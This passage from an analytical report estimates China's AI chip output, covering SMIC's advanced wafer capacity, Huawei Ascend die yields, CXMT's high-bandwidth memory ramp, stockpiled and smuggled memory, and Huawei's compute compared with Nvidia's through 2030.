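The 100,000-wafer target covers all of China, not just SMIC. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) names Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, and several companies linked to Huawei as part of the effort. The target still looks very ambitious. SMIC's total capacity across all processes grew from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the year to September 2026, according to Global Times. SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026)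 counts each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, so the increase equals about 44,000 300 mm wafers a month. Going from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 would take nearly twice that increase, all of it in advanced processes, which are more difficult. Foreign chipmaking machines also still far outperform Chinese ones, according to KrASIA.

SemiAnalysis also claims that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to get "millions of Ascend die per month", which can't be right for the 910-series die. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies before any losses, and at a 30% yield only 480,000 work. Even the smaller 950 die, at the better of the two yields, gives only about 1.4 million working dies a month. SemiAnalysis probably meant millions per year, since 480,000 a month is nearly 6 million a year. It also claims that all of SMIC's advanced capacity could make tens of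 millions of Ascend dies a year, which is correct at a 30% yield.

### Huawei's own factories

Huawei also wants to make its own dies. According to SemiAnalysis, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it bought almost none. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, which raised $2.8 billion. SemiAnalysis says the money is going into factories that Huawei's employees run solely for Huawei.

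In September 2025, SemiAnalysis cited reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. There is little sign that this has happened. Tom's Hardware's 2026 article says Huawei was still adding two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and that they could overtake SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. That description might leave out a factory that supplied only its owner, since a foundry makes chips for other companies, but Tom's Hardware also names SMIC as the 950PR's manufacturer.

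Huawei's plants would help AI chip production even if they never made an Ascend chip. If they took over production of some of Huawei's other chips, SMIC could use the freed wafer capacity to make AI chips for Huawei or Cambricon.

### Is logic the limit?

Huawei's needs in 2026 look small compared with SemiAnalysis's capacity figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips consists of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs. If a fifth of packages fail, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies for the 950s and 1.1 million for the 910Cs. At the yields in the table, that takes 7,000 to 11,000 wafers a month, or fewer if some of the 910C dies came from TSMC. Morgan Stanley similarly estimated that SMIC would use 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend.

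Huawei would use at most a quarter of the 45,000 to 60,000 wafers available each month, which is why SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both consider memory the tighter limit. Huawei's product line supports this view. Half the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate are 950PRs, which pair good logic dies with slower memory. Huawei would be unlikely to use its dies this way if they were the scarcest part.

But Huawei's AI chips share SMIC's advanced lines with other products, the biggest of which is probably Huawei's own phone processor. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. That is about 33 million a year. A wafer holds roughly 460 dies of 137 mm², so at a yield of 70% to 80%, making that many chips would take another 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month.

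Cambricon would need fewer wafers. JP Morgan expected it to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, according to 3DTested. If each chip uses one die about the size of the 910C's and one die in five works, making them would take about 2,000 wafers a month.

Together these products need roughly 17,000 to 22,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate is about twice that, but Nikkei's figure of less than 20,000 would leave no spare capacity.

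SMIC's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use, offers a rough check. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that it rose from 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 97.3% in the third. This figure covers the whole company, and even 60,000 advanced wafers a month would be only about 12% of its capacity. But it implies that SMIC's idle capacity across all its lines was about 13,000 300 mm wafers a month. If SMIC could make 45,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month, it was therefore making at least 32,000, and Ascend, Kirin and Cambricon chips account for at most 22,000 of those. Server processors and smaller companies' AI chips could account for the rest, and SMIC's figures may not count every line that serves Huawei. Still, a capacity below SemiAnalysis's estimate fits these numbers better.

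Another sign of scarcity is that China's government was already rationing SMIC's advanced capacity in late 2025. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls that capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. This doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis or Epoch AI, because the comparison is with design, not memory. Huawei's orders come first, so memory may limit Huawei while its smaller rivals wait for wafers.

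### When logic could hold Huawei back

Phones could take more wafers because Huawei's new Kirin 9050 is its first chip with LogicFolding, a technique that stacks one layer of logic on another. Each stack needs at least two good dies, so a phone may use more silicon than before. SemiAnalysis expects phones to take fewer wafers, because Huawei could cut back on phone chips and give the wafers to Ascend. Other Chinese phone makers can still buy from TSMC, so the country wouldn't run short of phones. Smartphone chips fell from 21.5% of SMIC's wafer revenue to 14.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), but that share includes older and simpler phone parts.

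SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei still uses shell companies to get networking chips and server processors made at TSMC. If the United States stopped this, SMIC would have to make those chips too, which would leave fewer wafers for Ascend.

A bigger change will come from the AI chips themselves, which will probably need much more silicon. Huawei plans for the 970 to have four times the computing power of the 950, while N+4 is only about 20% denser than N+3. If nothing else improved, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon, or six to seven dies of 400 mm². A wafer that supplies 25 of the 950 would then supply seven or eight of the 970. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds would reduce the difference, but probably not eliminate it.

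A surge in memory supply would have the same effect sooner. With enough memory for 5 million 950s a year, Huawei would need about 21,000 wafers a month at the yield in the phone example. That is more than Nikkei's figure for the whole country, but only about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure of 80,000 for 2027. Epoch AI also points out that Huawei could respond to scarce memory by pairing more logic with each gigabyte, which could itself make SMIC's wafers the limit.

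In November 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the prevailing view in the industry was that there would be a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He said supply and demand for AI memory may roughly balance after that, while computing chips may remain in short supply.

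## How much high-bandwidth memory can China obtain?

Huawei uses four kinds of memory in its AI chips: foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the December 2024 controls, HBM made in China, smuggled HBM, and slower memory. The foreign stockpile is nearly gone, and Chinese factories are only starting to make HBM. Beijing, too, seems to think memory limits production more than making the chips themselves does. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators in the 2025 trade talks asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

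### Why HBM is hard to make

A memory maker starts with DRAM dies designed for stacking. It etches thousands of narrow holes through each die and fills them with copper so signals can travel vertically. It then grinds the silicon down to a few dozen micrometres and bonds eight or more dies into a stack. Silicon this thin cracks and warps easily, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack.

HBM production loses dies at two stages, when the dies are made and when they are stacked. The SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If each layer has the same independent chance of failing, a 70% assembly yield for eight layers means that about 96% of layers succeed. At that rate, the assembly yield would be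 59% for 12 layers and 49% for 16.

HBM also uses a lot of wafers. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins.

Some AI chips need more HBM than others. A 910C takes eight stacks of 16 GB, while Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 take four stacks of 24 GB. A million stacks would be enough for 125,000 910Cs or 250,000 950DTs. If a fifth of packages fail, those figures fall to 100,000 and 200,000. Counting stacks exaggerates the difference in memory between the two chips, because a 950DT with 96 GB needs only a quarter less than a 910C with 128 GB.

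### The stockpile

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung had failed to break into the supply chain for Western AI chips and had memory to sell. It shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance. The US government and the press had signalled the restrictions months in advance, which gave buyers time to prepare.

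At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million after packaging losses of 20%. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026. Epoch AI's calculation goes as follows:

- Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
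- Since a fifth of packages failed, Huawei used up about 7.6 million stacks to make them.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, of which 280,000 would work.

The remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If only 70% of packages had worked, Huawei would have used 8.7 million stacks, leaving enough for just 150,000 working chips.

The two forecasts may also differ in what they count in the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI describes them as a stockpile from the last few months of 2024, but Patel and colleagues present them as everything that China had procured. If they also had to supply all the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024, Huawei would have used roughly 9.8 million stacks by the end of 2025, almost all of its share. This would fit SemiAnalysis's date and mean that Epoch AI's 280,000 is too high.

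Huawei can't use its remaining stockpile of high-bandwidth memory in its newest chip, the 950DT. The stockpile is mostly HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks that don't match the 950DT's layout or speed. Huawei can only use it to keep producing the 910C for longer.

### How much can CXMT make?

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of its roughly 265,000 monthly wafer starts went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

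Forecasts for 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The researcher Erich Grunewald expected 7 million stacks, enough for 875,000 910Cs before losses, and estimated that about 590,000 would remain after them. At the same loss rate, SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks would yield about 170,000.

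A rough calculation shows what could explain the difference:

stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × overall yield ÷ layers per stack

If each HBM die measures about 110 mm², roughly the footprint of a standard stack, a wafer holds about 580 dies. That is enough for 72 eight-layer stacks if nothing fails. At CXMT's estimated yield of 25%, a wafer produces about 18 stacks.

Timing affects the forecasts as much as yield does. CXMT would reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from a memory wafer to a finished chip, so only wafers that CXMT started by about the end of July can end up in that year's chips. With a steady ramp, that is roughly 100,000 wafers, or 1.8 million stacks, close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. A forecaster who applied the year-end rate to all 12 months would get 360,000 wafers and 6.5 million stacks, close to Grunewald's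 forecast. Epoch AI says that its two timing assumptions together cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

Better yields alone would probably not raise output to 7 million stacks. Even at a 70% yield, 100,000 wafers would produce only about 5 million.

The same method gives a rough path for later years if the yield stays at 25%.

| Year | HBM wafer starts per month at year-end | Share of CXMT's capacity | Wafers started in time for that year's chips | Stacks |
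|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | 100,000 | 1.8 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | 385,000 | 7 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 725,000 | 13 million |

On this path CXMT would reach Grunewald's figure a year late, and in 2028 alone it would make as many stacks as China had stockpiled from abroad.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for more. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. The XMC assumption looks generous. XMC has had a line for 3,000 wafers a month under construction since February 2024, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found no confirmed production. Making a tenth as much HBM as CXMT in 2028 would also require about three times that capacity.

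The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI forecasts would need about 1.2 million stacks at a packaging yield of 80%. Huawei would get only part of China's HBM and XMC would make some of it, so CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks. SemiAnalysis forecasts more but smaller stacks, so the two forecasts imply nearly the same amount of memory. However, Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

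### What happened in 2026

CXMT seems to have fallen behind even the lower forecasts. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT aimed to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and to open a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* put the HBM3 launch in the first half of 2026 but said CXMT had not yet placed any orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues thought the company was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the Shanghai plant was still under construction and that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume.

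CXMT has moved faster on HBM3E, the next generation. At the end of August, The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said CXMT was producing small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from late October, put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of its sources expected limited production within two months, and one said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

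These yields are about what SemiAnalysis had assumed, although its model was for HBM3. The schedule is the bigger problem for the 2026 forecasts. HBM that CXMT starts making in November or December won't be in finished chips until the spring of 2027. To supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026, CXMT would have had to start most of the wafers by July, and there is little sign that it did. Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which would worsen the 2026 shortfall.

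Huawei doesn't say who makes the memory for the 950DT, so it could have another supplier. But 240,000 looks more like an upper bound than a median. If the true number were half that, Huawei's total output for 2026 would be about 8% lower.

Digital Today, a Korean news site, gave a much higher forecast during the year, reporting that CXMT would switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM. Wccftech's *China largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* traces the number to another Korean outlet, MK. With a 25% yield, CXMT would make 13 million stacks in a full year at that rate. In SemiAnalysis's projection, CXMT doesn't reach that rate until early 2028.

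CXMT also has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Its gross margin was 89.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026), and Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of its sales are of ordinary DRAM. CXMT didn't mention HBM in its prospectus. The company had 285 billion yuan (about $43 billion) in cash at the end of September, so it could easily pay for an HBM expansion. Wang and colleagues expect the government to pressure it into one, because the Chinese state wants AI chips more than profits from phone and server memory.

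### Slower memory

Huawei has got around part of the shortage with the 950PR, which has as much memory as the 910C but reads it at half the speed. Huawei calls this memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM.

Epoch AI's reading also fits the supply figures better. If all 750,000 950PRs used conventional HBM in 16 GB stacks, they would need about 6 million stacks, more than three times what CXMT could plausibly have supplied in time. Either the memory is easier to make than conventional HBM, Huawei has a large unidentified source, or Huawei is making far fewer 950PRs than it planned.

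The slower memory reduces speed most when a model is generating text. Suppose each chip holds 80 gigabytes of parameters, which it must read again for every token. At 1.6 terabytes a second, a 950PR needs at least 50 milliseconds to read them all, which limits it to 20 tokens a second for each user. A 950DT, at 4 terabytes a second, needs at least 20 milliseconds, which limits it to 50 tokens a second. Either chip can serve many users each time it reads the parameters, but it must also read the stored context of every user's conversation, so longer conversations use more bandwidth.

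When processing a prompt, the chip can handle thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so the 950PR can roughly keep up with the 950DT. Huawei plans to use the 950PR to process users' prompts and the 950DT to generate the answers, which reduces the need for HBM but doesn't eliminate it.

The 950PR is also a poor choice for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Writing the attempts is much of the work, and the chip's slow memory slows it down. This is probably why SemiAnalysis dismissed slower memory so firmly in 2025. Although the 950PR has sold well, the objection still applies to training.

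Chinese buyers will pay much more for fast memory. A 950PR card sells for more than 80,000 yuan (about $12,000), while Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for a 950DT in September, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The two chips have the same logic die, but the 950DT has faster memory, which presumably explains most of the threefold price difference. Huawei's quote for the 950DT is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed.

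Huawei could rely on slower memory for longer than it plans to, though Epoch AI sees no sign of this in the company's Ascend roadmap through 2029. New model designs that need less bandwidth would make chips with slower memory more useful, but they would also help Nvidia.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates that 230,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 (80,000 950DTs and 150,000 910Cs) depend directly or indirectly on smuggled HBM. Without smuggling, the total would fall to about 1.27 million.

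No one has counted the HBM stacks smuggled into China, so Epoch AI estimates the quantity from the excess revenue of the two Samsung distributors. It assumes that all of this revenue came from HBM for China at $15 per gigabyte, and that Huawei received 80% of the memory. It calls the estimate highly speculative. The chip numbers imply excess revenue of about $450 million for 2025 and $180 million for 2026, some of which may not have come from HBM.

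The price is also uncertain. The Standard's September report quotes Reuters' sources as saying that Chinese buyers on the grey market typically pay several times the price elsewhere. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only a third as much memory, enough for about 77,000 chips instead of 230,000. But the distributors may have charged much less than the final buyers paid, with middlemen taking the difference. The estimate could also be too low, because it counts sales by only these two companies.

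SemiAnalysis's view of smuggling has changed. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that smuggling through distributors had stopped, since the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but they didn't rule out other sources. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3. They also expected the global shortage to make the three big memory makers less willing to risk breaking the export controls, because they can sell their entire output elsewhere.

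### What the ramp to 2030 requires

Chinese HBM output should grow quickly from a low base. Forecasts for 2030 depend mainly on how many DRAM wafers China can process, what share of them goes to HBM, and how many of the resulting stacks work.

Forecasts of CXMT's total capacity have risen quickly. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, and nine months later the firm expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. Morgan Stanley also thinks 500,000 is possible by 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). The factories CXMT is building could eventually raise its capacity to about 600,000.

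Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 goes well beyond this. It assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times the rate Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026. Even the estimate of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month that Epoch AI cites for the whole country would need a large contribution from CXMT's rivals, and few of them look ready. Tom's Hardware reports that Fujian Jinhua makes DDR4, an older type of DRAM, on a 25 nm process, and that SwaySure's 28 nm line is unfinished. The analyst Jim Handy doubts that SwaySure's line could make HBM at all. If CXMT were the only supplier and used 30% of 600,000 DRAM wafers a month for HBM, it would make 180,000 HBM wafers, less than a third of the number in Epoch AI's scenario.

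The 30% share is an extrapolation from SemiAnalysis's forecasts, which rise from 9% in 2026 to 20% in 2028 and already account for government pressure. CXMT would have little commercial reason to reach 30% unless HBM became more profitable or ordinary DRAM became cheaper.

Higher yield could make up for much of the missing capacity. If CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would get nearly three times as many stacks from the same wafers. But it has to improve while moving to newer products, which tend to start with low yields. Its next DRAM process will also have to print finer features without EUV machines.

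Chip designers want taller stacks because a package has room for only a few stacks, so more layers mean more memory per chip. But in the earlier example, going from eight layers to 12 lowers the assembly yield from 70% to 59%, so the same wafers would give about 16% less working memory. SK Hynix, which has far more experience than Chinese manufacturers, told investors in 2026 that using fewer layers per stack was a way to make more stacks with the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

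Future Ascend chips will also each need more memory. Epoch AI assumes a 2030 chip with 384 GB, four times as much as the 950DT it expects in 2026. Eighteen times as many HBM wafers would then supply only about four and a half times as many chips at today's yield, or nine times as many if the yield doubled.

The memory must also become much faster. Huawei's roadmap schedules the Ascend 970 for late 2028, with 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks this would require memory between HBM3E and HBM4, while CXMT's best samples in October 2026 performed more like HBM3. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close this gap with a custom design that doesn't follow the industry standard, but CXMT would have to mass-produce it within about two years.

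## How does Huawei's output compare with American output in computing power?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Other analysts' figures for that year range from about 1% to 5%. The analysts differ mainly in how many chips they expect Huawei to make and in whether they compare it with Nvidia alone or with all American chip designers.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

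Epoch AI reaches its estimate by converting each type of chip into H100-equivalents.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | 0.5 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.6 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip is six to seven times slower, so Nvidia produces roughly 26 times as much computing power. Nvidia's output for 2026 would exceed the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

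Errors in the estimate of Huawei's chip production would change its share by only a couple of percentage points. If Huawei made only 500,000 of the 950PRs it planned, and half as many 950DTs with Chinese memory as Epoch AI expects, its share would fall from 3.8% to about 3%. At the most favourable ends of Epoch AI's ranges, it would reach 6%.

### Chip against chip

Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times as many as the 2 quadrillion performed by Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 does 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The 950 does 4-bit arithmetic only twice as fast as 8-bit, so at 8 bits the B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950.

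Epoch AI expects the gap in 4-bit speed to reach 17.5 times in 2027. It gets this figure by dividing the speed of Nvidia's new Rubin chip, 35 quadrillion operations per second, by that of Huawei's Ascend 950. But the Ascend 960, now due in the first quarter of 2027, should be twice as fast as the 950. If it arrives on time, the gap will be about nine times. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is the 970, due in late 2028. Huawei's best chip would then be about four years behind.

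Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in performance per dollar, or did until recently. Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, at which the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the $37,500 or so that Huawei was quoting in September, the B300 provides more than six times as much compute per dollar and nearly twice the bandwidth. But few Chinese buyers can get a B300 at the American price, so Huawei doesn't have to match its performance per dollar.

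### With Chinese memory alone

The 2026 total includes stockpiled and smuggled memory, and 750,000 chips with slow memory. Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make using only HBM from Chinese factories. In 2026, it could make 240,000 of the 950DT chips, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million, which would put Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

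Epoch AI splits the gap into parts:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

Usable HBM depends on how many wafers each side's memory makers start and how much functioning memory they get from each wafer. Compute per gigabyte depends on how much arithmetic capacity the chip designer pairs with that memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
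| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory makers would close most of the HBM gap in two years, but the compute gap would only halve, because Nvidia's chips will do far more computation per gigabyte of memory. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main product in 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory and perform 38 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about nine times as many as the Ascend 960.

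The Rubin Ultra's memory is also the weakest assumption in the 2028 comparison. Early reports gave the chip 1 terabyte, while more recent ones say Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB. The model calculates Nvidia's chip output from its HBM supply, so a Rubin Ultra with the same logic and 512 GB would halve that output and raise Huawei's share from 1% to about 2%.

More smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a deliberately implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Huawei would still make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

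### The 2030 case

Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably grow between those years, so Huawei's would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's 2030 output.

The calculation starts from Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese HBM and assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. Huawei has published no specifications for this chip, so Epoch AI assumes that speed will keep doubling with each Ascend generation, which would bring the 980 to 16 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

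At that speed a 980 would count as about four H100s, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. Each would have eight times the computing power of a 950, which would take about 13 dies of 400 mm² on SMIC's N+4 process unless the design improved. If die yields matched those estimated for the 950 and a fifth of packages failed, SMIC and its domestic rivals would have to supply 60,000 to 125,000 wafers a month for this chip alone. China is aiming for about 100,000 advanced wafers a month for all purposes within a year or two. So by 2030, the supply of logic dies could keep Huawei from making even that many 980s.

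### Putting the other estimates in the same unit

IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026 and American designers 6.89 million. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, repeated these numbers to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He wrote in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that Huawei would produce about 1% to 2% as much as the United States.

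IFP equates its American total with 26.1 million H100-equivalents, so each B300-equivalent counts as about 3.8 H100s. IFP measures chips by "total processing performance", the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This measure takes into account the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, a B300 is worth only about 2.3 H100s.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even with deliberately high estimates of its chip production. His median case has half as many chips (400,000 in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027), and Huawei's computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027.

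| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei, H100-equivalents | American output, H100-equivalents | Huawei's output as a share of American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 880,000 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 3.8% |
| IFP | 235,000–606,000 | 26.1 million (all designers) | 0.9–2.3% |
| IFP, Nvidia only | 235,000–606,000 | 16.4 million (Nvidia) | 1.4–3.7% |
| McGuire, high case | 1.3 million | roughly 30 million (Nvidia, implied by his share) | 4% |

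Much of the difference between IFP's and Epoch AI's estimates disappears once both compare Huawei with Nvidia, and most of the rest is due to timing. IFP wrote in October 2025 and based its range on two earlier forecasts. The low end equals about 310,000 910Cs, close to what SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory alone could support. The high end matches Bloomberg's report of 1.6 million dies. Neither forecast included 750,000 chips with slower memory. Huawei had been mass-producing those chips for months by the time Feith cited the estimate.

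McGuire's percentage is close to Epoch AI's, but he expects both Huawei and Nvidia to make more chips. He projects that Nvidia will make 6.75 million in 2026 and just over 10 million in 2027, with each new model accounting for 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. His figures imply that Nvidia will produce about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2027, which Epoch AI doesn't expect until 2028. This growth in Nvidia's output explains how Huawei's share can fall by more than half while its chip count grows fivefold.

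McGuire, Feith and IFP all argue for strict export controls, and a small Chinese share helps their case. But Epoch AI's later, higher estimate of Huawei's output still leaves the share below 4%.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out much of both countries' production. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it designed itself. IFP estimates that Nvidia accounts for 63% of American production, based on Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging. IFP also cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that all other Chinese designers together produced half as much compute as Huawei in 2025.

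Applying those ratios to Epoch AI's numbers gives about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for China and 36.5 million for the United States. China's total is 3.6% of the American total, almost the same percentage as before, because Huawei and Nvidia each account for about two-thirds of their country's output. McGuire expected the American lead to be larger when other chipmakers were included. He estimated that Google's chips added 34% to Nvidia's compute in 2025, while Cambricon's planned output would add 12% to Huawei's.

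### Memory bandwidth

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on compute. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, its total bandwidth will be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the equivalent percentage for compute in each year.

Nvidia's history explains much of the difference. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a company four years behind Nvidia would have chips with about one-seventh of the speed but nearly half the bandwidth. Huawei's 950DT compares with Nvidia's B300 in almost exactly this way, with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth against 8.

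The 1.4% covers only the 950DTs with Chinese memory. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate also includes other chips, such as the 950PR, with 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the 910C, with 3.2. Adding these makes Huawei's total about four times as large, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's. This is the most favourable reasonable measure of Huawei's 2026 output, and Nvidia's total is still well over 15 times Huawei's.

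The number format can matter just as much. IFP calculated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much newly made compute as China in 2026 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran at 8 bits, and 49 times as much if developers made full use of 4 bits. In December 2025, IFP saw no evidence that anyone was training large models in a way that benefited from the 4-bit format.

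### Large linked systems

Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system has about 310 H100-equivalents of compute, nearly twice as much as a rack of 72 B300s. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips and has about 4,100 H100-equivalents, about as much as 25 of those racks. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* repeats Huawei's argument that such systems let Chinese chips match the computing capacity of systems built on advanced Nvidia chips.

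This can be true of a single system, but connecting chips doesn't increase the total number of chips. Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950s would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. McGuire calculated that even in his high case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs and fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by the end of 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 racks. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. At 384 chips each, that is about 400,000 chips, which fits the production estimates.

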